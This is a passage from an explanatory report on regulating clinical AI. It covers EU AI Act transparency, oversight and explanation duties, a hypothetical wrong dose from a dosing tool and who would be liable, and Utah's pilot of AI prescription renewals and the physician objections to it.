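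Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires developers to make a high-risk system clear enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and limitations. A validated answer with a confidence figure could meet much of this duty. A reasoning trace might help users interpret an answer, but it couldn't replace the accuracy figures.

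Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A reasoning trace could be one of the "interpretation tools and methods available" that the article refers to, but developers are free to use others.

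Overseeing a system also doesn't necessarily mean reviewing every answer. For certain systems that identify people from their biometric data, Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it, but it has no such rule for diagnoses or doses. A hospital might satisfy the article by monitoring error rates, training its staff and making recommendations easy to reject. This approach would suit a system with zero-shot reliability.

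Awareness of automation bias may not protect patients much, since even the trained physicians in Qazi's study followed bad advice. The July amendments also weakened the Act's general duty on training. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure their staff knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation that used the AI system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it could help a patient whom a triage system placed too low in the queue, but not one whose doctor relied on an AI medical device to choose a dose. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that ranks emergency patients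 without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis.

Neither a trace nor a confidence figure would satisfy Article 86 on its own. The patient is entitled to know what part the system played in the decision, which a trace doesn't record. It is also unclear what practical effect the right has yet, because it has applied since August 2026 but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

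### A wrong dose in a crowded department

Suppose the 80-year-old woman from the kidney example arrives in an emergency department and needs a blood thinner. The hospital's dosing tool leaves out the factor for women, estimates her clearance at 33.3 mL/min instead of 28.3, and recommends the full dose with 97% confidence. The doctor has eleven other patients and accepts the recommendation. Two days later the woman has a serious bleed.

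In the United States, the dosing tool would not qualify for FDA's exemption from device regulation if the developer sold it for urgent decisions. It is less clear whether choosing this dose counts as urgent. FDA considers software that recommends an antidote for poisoning with digoxin, a heart drug, to be time-critical and therefore treats it as a device. But software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin is one of FDA's examples of software that can be exempt. The dosing tool falls between these two examples. Either way, FDA's decision about the tool would not determine whether the doctor had been careless.

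A state medical board would examine the doctor's conduct. It would probably not accept "The tool was 97% confident" as a sufficient rationale. "Her clearance was above 30" would be better, but the figure was wrong, and checking it with a calculator would have revealed the error. If the tool had displayed its trace, the doctor could have seen that the calculation left out a factor, which might have saved the patient. But if the doctor had missed the omission, the trace would be evidence that the error was visible, and the error may look obvious to someone who reads the trace months later with no other work competing for attention.

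Separate liability rules decide who compensates the patient. In an American malpractice case, a court would generally ask whether the doctor took the care a reasonably competent doctor would have taken. The patient might also sue the hospital or the developer. In Europe, the Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient who shows that a defect caused the harm doesn't have to prove the developer was negligent, and a doctor's contributing mistake doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the patient. A saved trace could help the patient prove the defect.

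There is a good case for holding the doctor responsible, because the patient then has an identifiable person to question, and that person has the authority to refuse the recommendation. Doctors who may have to defend a decision also have a reason to check the weight and the arithmetic, and to press their hospital for better tools. Specialists can also be a safeguard, as the radiologists in Spitzer's trial were when they could see the scan.

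But a duty to review can also place blame on people who can't review effectively. If doctors miss the tool's errors as often as junior clinicians missed hallucinations, most of the wrong doses will reach patients, and under the federation's policy the doctors would be accountable for any harm. Ashoo argues that this expectation made sense in 2024, but that later research has undermined the assumption that physician review and AI education reliably protect patients. Blaming the doctor also gives the developer less reason to reduce wrong doses.

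The fairest division of blame depends on what the doctor could have checked in the time available. Recalculating kidney clearance takes less than a minute, so it is reasonable to expect a doctor to do so when prescribing a drug with a kidney-function threshold. It would be much less reasonable to blame the doctor if the tool missed an interaction that only a specialist would think to look for. The developer and the hospital are better placed to prevent that error because they can test the tool on thousands of patients.

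### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

Utah is testing AI prescription renewals and plans to remove the doctor's review. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state called this the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system participate legally in such decisions. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah waives parts of its medical licensing rules in such agreements.

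The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled or addictive drugs, or changing a treatment plan. In the first phase, a licensed physician reviews and approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 physicians, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, because the patient may need a different dose or have developed side effects. Patients who keep refilling without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that the state had not consulted it first. Utah kept the programme running, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong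 safeguards and continued physician oversight.

ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports early results in which the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, which looks like abstention in practice. It also reports that the reviewing physicians mostly agreed with the AI's recommendations.

The reviewers' agreement with the AI is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they saw its recommendation first and automation bias could have led them to approve a bad one. A better test would have physicians decide each case before seeing the AI's recommendation, then follow the patients to see whether any were harmed.

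If Utah ends the physician's review, the Cures Act exemption can't cover the AI's decisions, because the exemption requires that a health professional be able to review the basis for them. The state boards' policy would also be hard to apply, since no doctor would have accepted the recommendation. The federation partly foresaw this in 2024, when it advised boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine so that the boards could continue to oversee those who provide care, "human or otherwise". The law in most states still assumes that a licensed person writes the prescription, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.
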